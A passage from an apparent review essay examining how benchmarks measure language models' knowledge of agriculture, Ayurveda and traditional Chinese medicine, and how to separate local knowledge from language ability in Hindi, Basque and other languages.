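The references for farmers' questions are also less certain than those for the manual questions. For each question, an author of the paper narrowed the corpus to a shortlist, typically of 5 to 15 passages, and picked the one that best answered it. A practicing extension officer independently checked 69 of the choices. Relying on a single annotator can hide disagreement. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), a test of how well programs find the right agricultural document, three people separately matched 400 farmers' queries to documents, and for 100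 of the queries no document was chosen by a majority. If the same share applied to KrishokChat's 350 scored questions, almost 90 would have a reference that other annotators might reject.

That test's scores exclude the 100 disputed queries. The paper notes that a query may have been ambiguous, or that several documents may have answered it properly. Excluding these queries makes the scores easier to interpret, but it probably also removes many of the questions whose answers depend on details the farmer didn't give, which can make a benchmark built from real questions more like an exam.

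Collis and colleagues used a smaller sample of 114 questions in English, with reference answers written by agronomists in Kenya and India. The agronomists chose some of the questions themselves and took others from 28,896 that users had put to the AIEP services. The team has kept the set private to prevent contamination. Agronomists then rated several models' replies for correctness, completeness, relevance, usefulness for action and clarity. The ratings were very high, with no statistically significant differences between models.

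With only 114 questions, the test could easily have missed real differences between the models. The high ratings are good evidence that models can give advice that agronomists find sound in general, but weaker evidence that the advice suits a particular farmer's field, because agronomists can judge a reply only against the details in the question. If those details don't include fertilizer the farmer has already applied, an agronomist can't mark the model down for recommending more.

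The opposite complaint is that models are too vague. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) contrasts "apply fertilizer appropriately" with an instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting. The specific instruction is more useful if the figures suit the field, but it does more harm than the vague one if they don't. A benchmark that rewards detail therefore has to check that the details are right for the place, or it will reward models for inventing them.

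One remedy is to give the model the missing facts. *Kissan-Dost* (2026), an advisory system for small farms in the Punjab region, adds soil sensor readings and the weather forecast to each question. Its makers found so few local datasets that they generated 99 test queries, 33 each on maize, sugarcane and spinach. A query that includes the soil's acidity and nutrient levels is much more likely to have one right answer. Most small farmers have no sensors, though, so the test measures how a model performs under unusually good conditions.

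*MIRAGE* (2025) draws on 285,393 real consultations from Ask Extension, a national US service on which university faculty, extension staff and trained volunteers answer the public's questions. The records run from 2012 to 2025 and can include photographs, the date and the location. A tester could use the date and location to check whether a reply suits Oregon in April, which is impossible with an ordinary exam question. Photographs also matter because farmers often can't name the disease they are asking about. *AgMMU* (2025), another benchmark with images, found that models often lacked the knowledge to draw the right conclusion from the details of a situation.

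### Does the advice help?

A correct answer is useful only if the farmer can understand it and act on it. The research company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 users of the AIEP services. The share who would warmly recommend the service exceeded the share who would not by 60 percentage points on average, compared with 40 for other digital farm services in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. But about a third of users said the information was not easy to understand, and people with less schooling were more likely to say so.

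Among those who had not followed the advice, half said they couldn't get or afford the inputs. Such advice would count as correct on an exam. The survey probably understates the problem, because 30 percent of the respondents had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification, an unusually high share for small farmers.

*Pezego-HITL* (2026) surveyed 36 farmers in Ghana who used a system in which extension officers check the AI's drafts. The farmers strongly agreed that the officer's check made them trust the advice more, and most estimated that the system had saved most of their crop. These answers don't prove a direct benefit to livelihoods, although the paper concludes that they do, because there was no comparison group and farmers can't observe what would have happened to the same crop without the advice.

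Randomized trials could settle how AI advice affects farmers' yields and incomes. Collis and colleagues cite trials of older digital services, which found that video lessons led farmers to adopt new practices and that text messages had modest effects at low cost. In January 2026, partners in the AIEP program were still preparing evaluations of AI advice, and no trial results appear to have been published yet.

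Direct comparisons with extension officers are also scarce. In the AIEP test, agronomists wrote the reference answers and rated the models, but the paper gives no ratings of the agronomists' own answers. An officer who can inspect the crop in the field would have a large advantage over a chatbot, but many farmers don't have that choice. Collis and colleagues report fewer than one extension officer for every 750 farmers in India and one for every 1,000 in Kenya, so for many people the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a neighbor or a shopkeeper.

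Some failures happen before the question reaches the model. Users of the AIEP services often speak instead of typing, and software transcribes and translates their words. In one case, it turned the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" into the word for mosquitoes, so the system searched for the wrong thing. Translation programs also sometimes turn a spelling of the word for paddy rice into "money". Even a model with a perfect score on written questions would give useless answers to questions garbled in this way.

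### What exams are good for

The best argument for exams is that their answers are mostly settled. An answer about nitrogen fixation can be marked wrong without guessing what a farmer meant. Exams also cover a whole profession, while farmers' questions tend to cluster around a few urgent problems. *Agribot* reports that most of the queries in its log were repeats. A test made only from farmers' questions might never show that a model knows nothing about a rare but devastating disease.

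A model that fails an agronomy exam is therefore a poor choice as a farm adviser. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model would advise farmers well, because the exam format excludes most local questions. Each question needs one answer that the examiner can defend to thousands of candidates, and questions that depend on conditions in a particular field rarely have one. State exams can avoid this problem by naming the district and the season, and some BhashaBench questions may do so.

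Using farmers' own questions does not remove the bias toward formal education that Devane and colleagues concede, because the answers still come from institutions:

| Benchmark | Who asked the questions | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| BhashaBench V1, agriculture | Examiners | Examiners' keys |
| *AgriEval* | Examiners | College-level and professional exams |
| SeedBench | GPT-4 | Research documents |
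| KrishokChat, farmers' questions | Farmers | Government publications |
| AIEP question set | Farmers and agronomists | Agronomists |
| *MIRAGE* | Members of the public | Faculty, extension staff and trained volunteers |

None of these benchmarks takes its answers from farmers' own experience. Reza and colleagues say that their sources exclude what farmers learn from each other. This choice is well justified especially for pesticides, because a neighbor's habit can be dangerous and an official dose has usually been tested in trials. It is harder to defend for sowing dates, which farmers can learn well from experience.

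An exam can still test some of this knowledge by asking the same question about several places. For example, early November is the right time to sow wheat in Ludhiana, but not in Lahaul or on unirrigated land in central India. A model that answers early November for all three has learned a common sowing date, but not how the date depends on location.

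## What counts as a correct answer in traditional medicine?

An answer about Ayurveda or traditional Chinese medicine is faithful if it matches the tradition's texts and teaching, and medically sound if it is true about what helps or harms a patient. In law, a faithful answer is usually also true, because the statutes and rulings in force determine what the law is. In traditional medicine, a faithful answer can be medically unsound, because a remedy described exactly as the tradition teaches it can still be useless or poisonous.

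### Two faithful answers

Ayurveda explains health as a balance of three doshas. Vata governs movement, pitta governs digestion and heat, and kapha gives the body structure and moisture. Devane and colleagues used a model to extract the Ayurveda items for BhashaBench V1, and their instructions to it include a sample question about the doshas. The question cites the Charaka Samhita, a classical Sanskrit text, as listing the fruit Haritaki among the best rejuvenating remedies, and asks which property of Haritaki the word "Tridoshahara" describes. The answer marked correct is that it balances all three doshas.

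That answer is faithful to the tradition, but clinical evidence can't confirm or refute it, because medicine has no accepted way to measure a dosha. A trial could test whether Haritaki relieves constipation, but the result wouldn't change the answer key. The question is also easy for anyone who knows that "tri" means three.

A practitioner of traditional Chinese medicine starts with pattern differentiation, which means matching the patient's symptoms, tongue and pulse to a recognized pattern, or syndrome. The practitioner then chooses a formula, a standard combination of herbs, and often adjusts it. For example, if the patient in an exam question has red, painful eyes, a bitter taste in the mouth, dark urine and a greasy yellow coating on the tongue, the textbook answer is Longdan Xiegan Tang, a gentian formula for heat and dampness in the liver and gallbladder.

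One ingredient of this formula is mu tong, the woody stem of a climbing plant. In the late twentieth century, many Chinese manufacturers used guan mu tong, which comes from a different plant and contains aristolochic acid, a substance that damages the kidneys and causes cancer of the urinary tract. Some people who took the pills for a long time developed kidney failure. China's drug regulator withdrew the official standard for guan mu tong in 2003, and manufacturers had to use a safer plant. The faithful answer to the exam question did not change, so the question does not test whether a model can report that some versions of the medicine were poisonous.

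### Where the keys come from

The correct answer to a TCM licensing question is usually whatever the official textbooks teach. China's national examination for practitioners is based on 18 such textbooks, according to *TCM-Eval* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). For Ayurveda, BharatGen lists both exams and standardized curricula as sources. Other answer keys come from classical texts, the case records of well-known physicians or, in part of LingLanMedBench, the national pharmacopoeia.

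A pharmacopoeia is good evidence of which plant a name refers to and what the official dose is, and a classical text is good evidence of what its author taught, but neither proves that a remedy works. Zhao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, compared models' answers with Chinese medicine guidelines. An answer key based on guidelines can be closer to the medical evidence if the panel that wrote them weighed clinical trials as well as custom.

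Ayurveda's classical authors disagree even on basic points. Panchakarma is a set of five cleansing treatments, and every list includes therapeutic vomiting, purging and medicines given through the nose. Followers of the Charaka Samhita add two kinds of enema, while followers of Sushruta, another classical author, count enemas as one treatment and add bloodletting. The question "Is bloodletting part of Panchakarma?" therefore has no single faithful answer unless it names the text.

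When books disagree, the best solution is to name the text in the question, as in the Haritaki example. Cheng and colleagues instead dropped every question with more than one plausible answer. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes the questions on which schools or practitioners differ, so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles them.

Disagreement is harder to remove from clinical cases. In one task in *MTCMB* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model has to name every disease and syndrome in a case and gets credit only if its labels match the key exactly. If two good practitioners would give the same labels in only 60 percent of these cases, a model as good as either would score about 60 percent. Kong and colleagues don't report how often practitioners agree, so it is hard to tell how bad a score of 40 percent is.

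### Which parts of Ayurveda do models know?

The Ayurveda part of BhashaBench V1 has 16 subdomains. The table shows percent accuracy in ten of them for GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and the base version of Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model.

| Subdomain | Items | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and statistics | 210 | 90.0 | 91.4 | 77.6 |
| Diagnostics and pathology | 80 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 65.0 |
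| Healthy living and public health | 453 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 67.3 |
| Gynecology and obstetrics | 847 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 47.0 |
| Toxicology and forensic medicine | 587 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Anatomy and physiology | 1,346 | 62.7 | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| General medicine | 3,134 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| Herbs and drug preparation | 2,972 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 38.4 |
| Classical texts and principles | 1,541 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 37.7 |
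| Panchakarma and rejuvenation | 1,308 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 32.5 |

The models did best in subjects that Ayurvedic students share with other medical students. A question about which statistical test to use has the same answer in any tradition, so the answer is true as well as faithful to the tradition. The subjects in the three lowest rows, which make up 39 percent of the items, are the most specifically Ayurvedic. Gemma-2-9B answered more than three quarters of the statistics questions correctly but did little better than guessing on Panchakarma.

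These scores suggest that the models of 2025 had learned much less about the tradition itself than about the modern subjects taught with it. Harder exam papers could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of a 45-point difference within one small model.

The results are less informative about safety. The nearest subdomain is toxicology, which the benchmark combines with forensic medicine, and GPT-4o missed more than a third of those questions. Some of these may be about how a classical author treated snakebite, and a wrong answer would then misstate the text but not necessarily be dangerous. On other questions, an answer that is faithful to the text could be dangerous, because some classical preparations contain mercury or lead by design.

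### TCM-Eval and its training corpus

TCM-Eval has 6,099 multiple-choice questions on TCM theory, TCM practice, Western medicine, and medical ethics and law. Of these, 5,499 come from ten years of the national licensing exam between 2003 and 2024. Licensed practitioners wrote the other 600 in the style of the exam. A team of medical experts checked the questions and answers in several rounds, with independent reviewers. The team calls the benchmark "dynamic" because it plans to keep adding questions to guard against contamination.

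The team also built its own model, ZMT-M1, by training DeepSeek-R1 further. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | All questions | 2024 exam | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZMT-M1 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.5 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 67.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.5 | 59.2 | 56.6 |

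The pass mark for human candidates is 60. Cheng and colleagues conclude that other models had seen the old exam papers, because those models did notably worse on the new questions. Kimi-K2's drop of almost 14 points fits this explanation. But 14 of the 33 other models in the results, including DeepSeek-R1, did better on the new questions than overall, so the conclusion holds for some models at most. Cheng and colleagues also rank GPT-4o below the small Qwen3-8B, although GPT-4o scored almost eight points higher in their results.

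ZMT-M1 was trained on 384,807 questions and answers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote many of them from the 18 textbooks, and the rest came from 1,601 mock exams. For each question, the model being trained wrote its reasoning and an answer, and the team kept the reasoning only if the answer matched the key. Medical experts wrote the reasoning for questions that the model repeatedly got wrong.

Training on the corpus can greatly improve exam scores. It raised a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters from 31.3 percent, not far above chance, to 81.5 percent, well above GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B, which already did well, gained only three points. After such training, a model's score on TCM-Eval mostly reflects training for this exam, so it can't be compared directly with the score of a model that hasn't had it.

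Training on the textbooks is legitimate, and ZMT-M1's 95.7 percent on the new questions is good evidence that it learned more than old answers. The mock exams are a bigger problem because their writers often reuse questions from real exams. Cheng and colleagues removed duplicates from the mock questions but don't describe checking them for test questions. Anyone who enters a model on the public leaderboard should therefore say whether it trained on this corpus. Otherwise, a small model that scores 82 percent could look more competent in TCM than a large one that scores 75, when the main difference is that the small one trained on mock exams.

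Keeping only the reasoning that leads to the answer key also teaches a model to justify the key even when the key is doubtful. The paper's showcase example asks which test doctors most commonly use to confirm epidemic meningitis, a bacterial infection of the membranes around the brain. DeepSeek-R1's answer was a spinal fluid culture, in which the bacterium is grown from a sample. ZMT-M1's answer matched the key, a stained smear from spots on the patient's skin, and its stated reasons were that the smear is faster and more often positive.

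Cheng and colleagues blame DeepSeek-R1's answer on a lack of TCM knowledge, but the question is about Western medicine. Growing the bacterium from spinal fluid or blood is a standard way to confirm this infection. The answer key is defensible because the question asks for the most common test, not the most conclusive. Still, a doctor could reasonably prefer DeepSeek-R1's explanation, and the benchmark would count that as an error.

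### MTCMB and the safety questions

Of the 7,100 items in MTCMB, 6,000 are multiple-choice exam questions. The rest include 100 questions on classical texts, several hundred clinical cases and 100 questions on safety. Half of the safety questions are multiple choice. In the other half, the model fills in a blank and another model, GLM-4-Air, grades the answer from 0 to 1.

The table shows some of the scores without worked examples. The exam column covers the eight full practice exams. Answers in the syndrome column must match exactly, and the prescription column combines scores for the formula and its ingredients.

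| Model | Exam | Diseases and syndromes | Prescriptions | Safety, fill-in | Safety, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 94.2 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.5 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 71.4 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86.6 | 32.3 | 37.0 | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 82.3 | 20.3 | 24.0 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 | 12.8 | 31.0 | 58.8 | 48.0 |

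Models that could pass the exam easily did far worse on cases. Kong and colleagues attribute this to weak clinical reasoning, but part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity with the expected labels. Claude 3.7's score on diseases and syndromes rose from 12.8 to 38.5 after it saw a few worked examples, which are unlikely to have taught it much medicine. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model specialized in medicine, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the exam but lower on both kinds of safety question.

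The safety scores look fairly high, yet Kong and colleagues call safety the most pressing concern. They report that every model frequently missed rare contraindications, circumstances where a treatment is dangerous, but they don't say how frequently. The multiple-choice part has only 50 questions, so Doubao's score of 90 percent means 45 correct answers, and its true rate could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 percent. Even the lower end might be acceptable for a student, but one dangerous answer in ten would be alarming in a tool that advises patients.

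Some of the figures need checking. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have identical scores on all 12 of the benchmark's tasks when tested without examples, so one set is probably a copying error. DISC-MedLLM, another medical model, got none of the 50 multiple-choice safety questions right. Random guessing would do better, so the model probably didn't answer in a form the scoring program could read.

The safety questions also partly test fidelity to the tradition, because they cover toxic herbs, pregnancy and acupuncture, and TCM has its own rules on all three. Some of these rules agree with modern toxicology, such as the warnings about aconite root, which can stop the heart. Others, such as parts of the traditional list of herbs that must never be combined, have much weaker evidence behind them. A model can learn the whole list from a textbook without knowing which warnings prevent deaths.

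### Fidelity or safety?

Students and practitioners need answers that are faithful to the tradition. A reply that doshas don't exist doesn't help someone preparing for a licensing exam, and a practitioner who asks what is in a formula wants the list of herbs. The review *A roadmap for medical large language models* likewise holds that a model's answers must fit the terminology and accepted practice of traditional Chinese medicine (TCM). *Performance Assessment of ChatGPT-4.0 and ChatGLM Series in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a study of advice on fatty liver disease, recommends special training in TCM, partly to stop models from confusing Chinese and Western concepts. The "liver" of a TCM pattern, for example, is not the organ that a blood test checks, and a model that confuses the two will mislead people in both systems.

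Patients need an answer that won't hurt them. They may be taking prescription drugs that react with herbs, or have an illness that no herb will cure in time. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has had a pressing pain in his chest for an hour and asks for a TCM formula:

| Reply | Faithful? | Medically sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Names a textbook pattern and recommends Danshen Yin, a formula containing the herb danshen | Yes | No. He may be having a heart attack, and danshen can strengthen warfarin and cause bleeding |
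| Tells him to call an ambulance and says nothing about TCM | Doesn't answer the question | Yes |
| Tells him to call an ambulance, warns him about danshen and warfarin, and explains how TCM would classify the pain | Yes | Yes |

An exam that asks only for the formula would give full marks for the first reply, which could kill him.

The two aims conflict less than this case suggests. A model that says "in Ayurveda, Haritaki balances the three doshas" has made a true statement about Ayurveda without claiming that the fruit cures anything. Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model would add "in Ayurveda". Safety also depends on fidelity, because a model that can't tell mu tong from guan mu tong can't warn anyone that guan mu tong is poisonous. But where the aims do conflict and the user is a patient, safety should come first. A student can check an unfaithful answer in a textbook,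 but a patient may be harmed by a dangerous answer before having the chance to check it.

None of these benchmarks clearly scores the same answer for both agreement with the exam key and safety. BhashaBench and TCM-Eval count agreement with the key. MTCMB does report safety separately, which matters because safety questions are only 1.4 percent of its items and would hardly affect an overall average. Its description doesn't mention interactions with prescription drugs or when to send a patient to a hospital.

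*A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment* introduces TCM-BEST4SDT, which has 600 questions and also treats safety as a separate task, alongside basic knowledge, medical ethics and treatment. Experts labeled the data and checked each other's work before passing it to independent reviewers. For treatment, a specially trained model scores how well the prescription fits the syndrome. This score measures fidelity, so a prescription could fit the syndrome perfectly and still react with the patient's other medicines.

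Prescriptions would be well suited to combining the two scores. A TCM practitioner could judge whether the formula suits the pattern, and a pharmacist could judge whether it is safe with everything else the patient takes, but the pharmacist would need to know the doses. In the larger of MTCMB's two prescription tasks, which has 200 cases, models list the herbs without doses, so a safe dose of aconite would score the same as a lethal one.

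## How much of a score reflects local knowledge?

A model can answer some questions from Indian farming exams without knowing anything about Indian farming. One example is the sample urea question in BhashaBench V1's extraction prompt, since supplying 120 kg of nitrogen takes 261 kg of urea in any country. To score the point, a model needs to know the proportion of nitrogen in urea, do one division, understand enough English to follow the question and reply in the expected form.

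The question would test local knowledge if it also asked how many standard bags the farmer must buy, because the answer depends on the size of an Indian bag. If a model gets 261 kg right but the number of bags wrong, the error is probably in the bag size.

Benchmarks made from exams contain both questions that require local knowledge and questions that don't, and usually report a single percentage. Discriminant validity here concerns how far that percentage reflects local knowledge rather than general knowledge, command of the language or skill with the format.

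### Sorting local questions from general ones

Real exam questions rarely come in such pairs, so someone has to label them. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) labelled 2,850 questions from MMLU, the English test of 57 subjects, taking 50 from each subject. Two hundred people, a mix of paid professionals and volunteers, did the labelling. At least three of them judged whether answering each question correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. A label counted if at least half of the people judging the question chose it.

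By this standard, 792 questions (28 percent) needed such knowledge. The share was 68 percent in the humanities, 5 percent in medicine and 2 percent in science and mathematics. Among the 792 questions, 64.5 percent of those with a regional label concerned North America and 20.4 percent concerned Europe. A Hindi translation of MMLU therefore partly tests a model's knowledge of the United States.

Some of the labels are debatable. Most of the "moral scenarios" questions count as culturally sensitive because, Singh and colleagues explain, the instructions mention moral standards in the US. But a model could answer many questions about right and wrong without knowing anything specific to the US.

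To test whether the labels matter for comparing models, the team ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions and again on each group. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank from the overall ranking on the general questions, by a total of 3.7 places, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the culturally sensitive ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge distorts the rankings, and recommend reporting the two groups separately.

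The recommendation is sensible, but the rank changes are weak evidence for the conclusion. The general questions make up 72 percent of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking more closely than one based on the sensitive questions. Humanities also account for 56 percent of the sensitive questions but only 10 percent of the general ones, so a model that is better at history than at mathematics would rank higher on the sensitive questions even if culture made no difference. Ranking the models on random groups of questions with the same size and subject mix would show how much the ranks change for reasons other than culture.

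National exams have the opposite problem, since many of their questions are general. About a third of the questions in *INCLUDE* required no regional knowledge. Romanou and colleagues labeled whole exams, so a urea calculation would get the same label as the rest of its agronomy exam. Among the regional categories, GPT-4o did worst on culture and next worst on laws and regulations. But the general questions were also among the hardest, because many were in mathematics and chemistry. A low score on local questions can't be attributed to missing local knowledge if the general questions in the same collection are just as hard.

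History allows a fairer comparison, because many countries test students on both their own history and world history. Using 11,148 such questions, Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better on world history than on national history in every language except Telugu. The subject, language and country are the same for both sets of questions, so this is fairly good evidence of a gap in local knowledge. However, the questions on national history may be more detailed. A Greek exam, for example, may expect more precise dates for Greek history than for Chinese history.

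*INCLUDE-2.0* uses GPT-5.5 to label each question individually. When two human annotators sorted 100 questions into the four kinds of regional knowledge, they agreed on only 76. The paper's main text presents this figure as agreement between people and the model, but according to the appendix, the model matched the human labels 79.5 percent of the time. Any score for "local knowledge" is therefore somewhat imprecise, whether people or a model label the questions.

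### The gap between English and Hindi

Devane and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 78.83 percent in English and 71.02 percent in Hindi on the law part of BhashaBench V1, and 62.75 and 54.73 percent on Ayurveda. The English and Hindi questions are different, so these gaps of about 8 points can't be attributed to language alone.

The English and Hindi questions are not matched. The team took them from whatever exams it could find in each language and describes no translation or pairing. CLAT, the main national entrance test for law schools, is in English and is meant for people who haven't yet studied law. The collection also includes exams for recruiting judges from states, several of which conduct much of their court business in Hindi. The Hindi questions may therefore be harder on average, in which case even a model with perfect Hindi would score lower on them.

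The size of the gap can still be informative, because every model was tested on the same two sets. The table shows how many points lower four large models scored in Hindi.

| Model | Law | Ayurveda | Agriculture | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.8 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.6 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 14.4 | 17.9 | 6.4 |

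DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B were 3 points apart on the English law questions, but DeepSeek-V3's score fell 13 points more than GPT-OSS-120B's in Hindi. Harder Hindi papers would have lowered both scores, so the extra drop probably comes from weaker Hindi or trouble with the answer format in Hindi. DeepSeek-V3 lost the least in finance, which complicates this explanation, though calculations may depend less on the language around them.

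In agriculture, much of the gap between English and Hindi scores is probably an effect of language rather than of harder Hindi exam papers. Qwen2.5-3B scored 44.6 percent on the English agriculture items and 32.7 percent on the Hindi ones, while the base version of Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi, which Nvidia adapted to Hindi, scored 36.7 and 36.5 percent. If the Hindi papers were 10 points harder, Nemotron should have lost something too, although its English score was already low and had less room to fall. In law, Nemotron scored 3 points lower in Hindi, so a real difference between the papers is more plausible there.

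A short limit on answer length can make a model seem weaker in a language than it is. In *INCLUDE*, Romanou and colleagues raised GPT-4o's limit from 50 tokens to 512, and its average score rose by about 3 points, with gains of 12.9 points in Malayalam and 17.2 in Uzbek. In the languages with the largest gains, GPT-4o often explained the context before naming its choice, so the shorter limit cut it off before it reached the answer.

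### Asking the same question in two languages

Parallel items remove the difference between papers. The tester asks each question in both languages, with the same options and the same key, and sorts the results into four groups:

| | Right in Hindi | Wrong in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in English** | The model knows the answer and can use it in both languages | The model knows the answer, but its Hindi is too weak or the Hindi version is faulty |
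| **Wrong in English** | The model can reach the answer only through Hindi, or the English version is faulty | The model doesn't know the answer, or the key is wrong |

These interpretations apply to patterns over many items. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right in exactly one of the two languages 37.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so a mismatch on one item is very weak evidence.

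*BhashaBench-Multi*, a dataset on AIKosh, the Indian government's data portal, could make this comparison possible for Indian law, farming, finance and Ayurveda. According to its description, it covers 22 Indian languages plus English. But each of the four fields has 22 files, and there are language tags for only English and 21 Indian languages, with Santali the one official language missing. The description omits who or what translated the items, whether anyone checked them, and whether every item appears in every language. A tester would need to know all three before attributing a gap between Tamil and English scores, for example, to language.

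*INCLUDE-2.0* has an English version of every item. The table compares percent accuracy, averaged over languages, on the benchmark's general questions and its region-embedded ones, which are about facts found mainly in local sources.

| Model | General, original language | General, English | Local sources, original language | Local sources, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
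| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 16 points higher on general questions when they were in English. These questions require no local knowledge, so the gap reflects a difference in language ability. On the local questions, it scored only a little above chance in its better language, which shows that it also lacks local knowledge.

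The three commercial models show the reverse pattern, scoring higher in the original language, especially on local questions. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 1 point higher on general questions and 6 points higher on local ones. Either these models recall local facts more easily in the language they learned them in, or local terms lose more of their meaning in translation. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations.

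The effect also varies within a language. On average, models scored 3.6 points higher on regional questions from mainland China when the questions were in Chinese, but 1.2 points lower on those from Hong Kong. This may be because Hong Kong has a lot of English-language writing about its own affairs.

The team also looked for facts that the models lack, defined as items on which 23 models together did no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6 percent of the questions about fixed facts tied to a place, but 34 percent of those from Ghana and 30 percent of those from Nigeria. However, on about half of these Ghanaian items, the models did significantly worse than chance. Ignorance alone would produce a score near 25 percent, and to fall well below that, the models must agree on a wrong answer. The likely causes are a shared misconception or an error in the answer key.

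### What translation can break

Even a fluent translation can change the correct answer to a question. Makhana Mornings' *An AI test can change meaning in translation* (2026), an article on an Indian news site, gives an invented example in which three notebooks at ₹20 each, less a ₹10 discount, cost ₹50. If the translator leaves out the discount, the correct answer becomes ₹60, but the answer key still lists ₹50, so the benchmark marks a model that answers ₹60 as wrong.

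Translation poses additional risks for questions on local subjects. The sample Ayurveda question in BhashaBench V1 asks what "Tridoshahara" means, and a translator who renders the word as "remover of the three doshas" gives away the answer. In law, translation can remove the clue to the country. A model might guess from the English phrasing of an exam question about the marriage age that it refers to India. In Urdu, the same question is just as likely to refer to Pakistan, where the usual answer is 18, not 21. *INCLUDE-2.0* avoids this problem by naming the country in every prompt.

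Other questions, such as which of four Hindi words is spelled correctly, can't be asked in English and shouldn't be translated. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in *INCLUDE-2.0*, with 28,000 of its 220,000 items, which may help explain why Gemini lost almost 6 points on general questions in English. If those questions required no local knowledge, the loss must come from the translations or from something else about the English versions.

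Checking translations is expensive. When Singh and colleagues had professionals review machine translations of MMLU into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, the reviewers edited 38.5 percent of the translations on average, though many edits presumably improved the style without affecting the answer. The team had used Google Translate rather than a language model because language models tend to favor text they wrote themselves. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, GPT-5.5 produced all the English versions and then took the test, and people did not check all of its translations.

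The direction of translation also affects which scores are lowered. Singh and colleagues translated out of English, so any meaning lost in translation lowers the scores in the other languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* translated into English, so any loss lowers the English scores. The two benchmarks could therefore lead readers to opposite conclusions about the same model's Hindi.

### Reading four scores

A better test would give each model four scores, for local and general questions in each of two languages. For Indian farming, an agronomist could write the questions in matched pairs, like the one about kilograms and bags of urea, so that only the need for a local fact makes the local question harder. The agronomist would write half of the pairs in Hindi and half in English, and a translator would supply the other version, so that any problems from translation would affect both languages. Someone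 who knows farming and reads both languages would answer every version without seeing the answer key. Every prompt would name India, and the scoring method would be the same throughout.

Here are invented results for three models:

| Model | General, English | General, Hindi | Indian, English | Indian, Hindi | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 84 | 55 | 54 | Reads Hindi well but knows little about Indian farming |
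| B | 85 | 65 | 80 | 60 | Knows Indian farming but reads Hindi poorly |
| C | 85 | 84 | 60 | 75 | Learned about Indian farming mostly from Hindi text, or the English versions are faulty |

Models A and B would get similar scores, 54 and 60, on a benchmark of Indian questions in Hindi, but for opposite reasons, so their developers would need different remedies. Model A needs to learn about Indian farms, while model B might do well if a program first translated farmers' questions into English.

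In the table, the general score in English minus the general score in Hindi measures the effect of language, which is 20 points for model B. The general score minus the Indian score in the same language measures the gap in local knowledge, which is 30 points for model A. Comparing the effect of language on general and Indian questions shows whether language matters more for local ones. Switching from English to Hindi lowers model B's score by 20 points on both kinds of question, but it lowers model C's general score by 1 point and raises its Indian score by 15.

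*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) uses much of this design for the Basque Country, a region of Spain and France with its own language. It has 4,756 trivia questions in Basque, which professional translators also put into English. About half the questions are on Basque culture, and the rest are on subjects of wider interest. Each question has three options, so guessing gives a score of about 33 percent.

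| Model | Global, English | Global, Basque | Local, English | Local, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 89.2 | 72.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.7 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| Llama 2 70B with further training on Basque text | 73.6 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo resembles model A, with almost no language effect and a local gap of about 20 points. Llama 2 is weak in both respects. Further training on Basque text raised Llama 2's score on local questions by 13 points, even when the questions were in English, but lowered its score on global questions in English by 4 points.

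That result is the best evidence here that a set of local questions can measure something other than general ability. The Basque training pushed local and global scores in opposite directions, which would not happen if both measured only general ability. The difference doesn't show up in the ordinary models that the team tested in English, whose local and global scores rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

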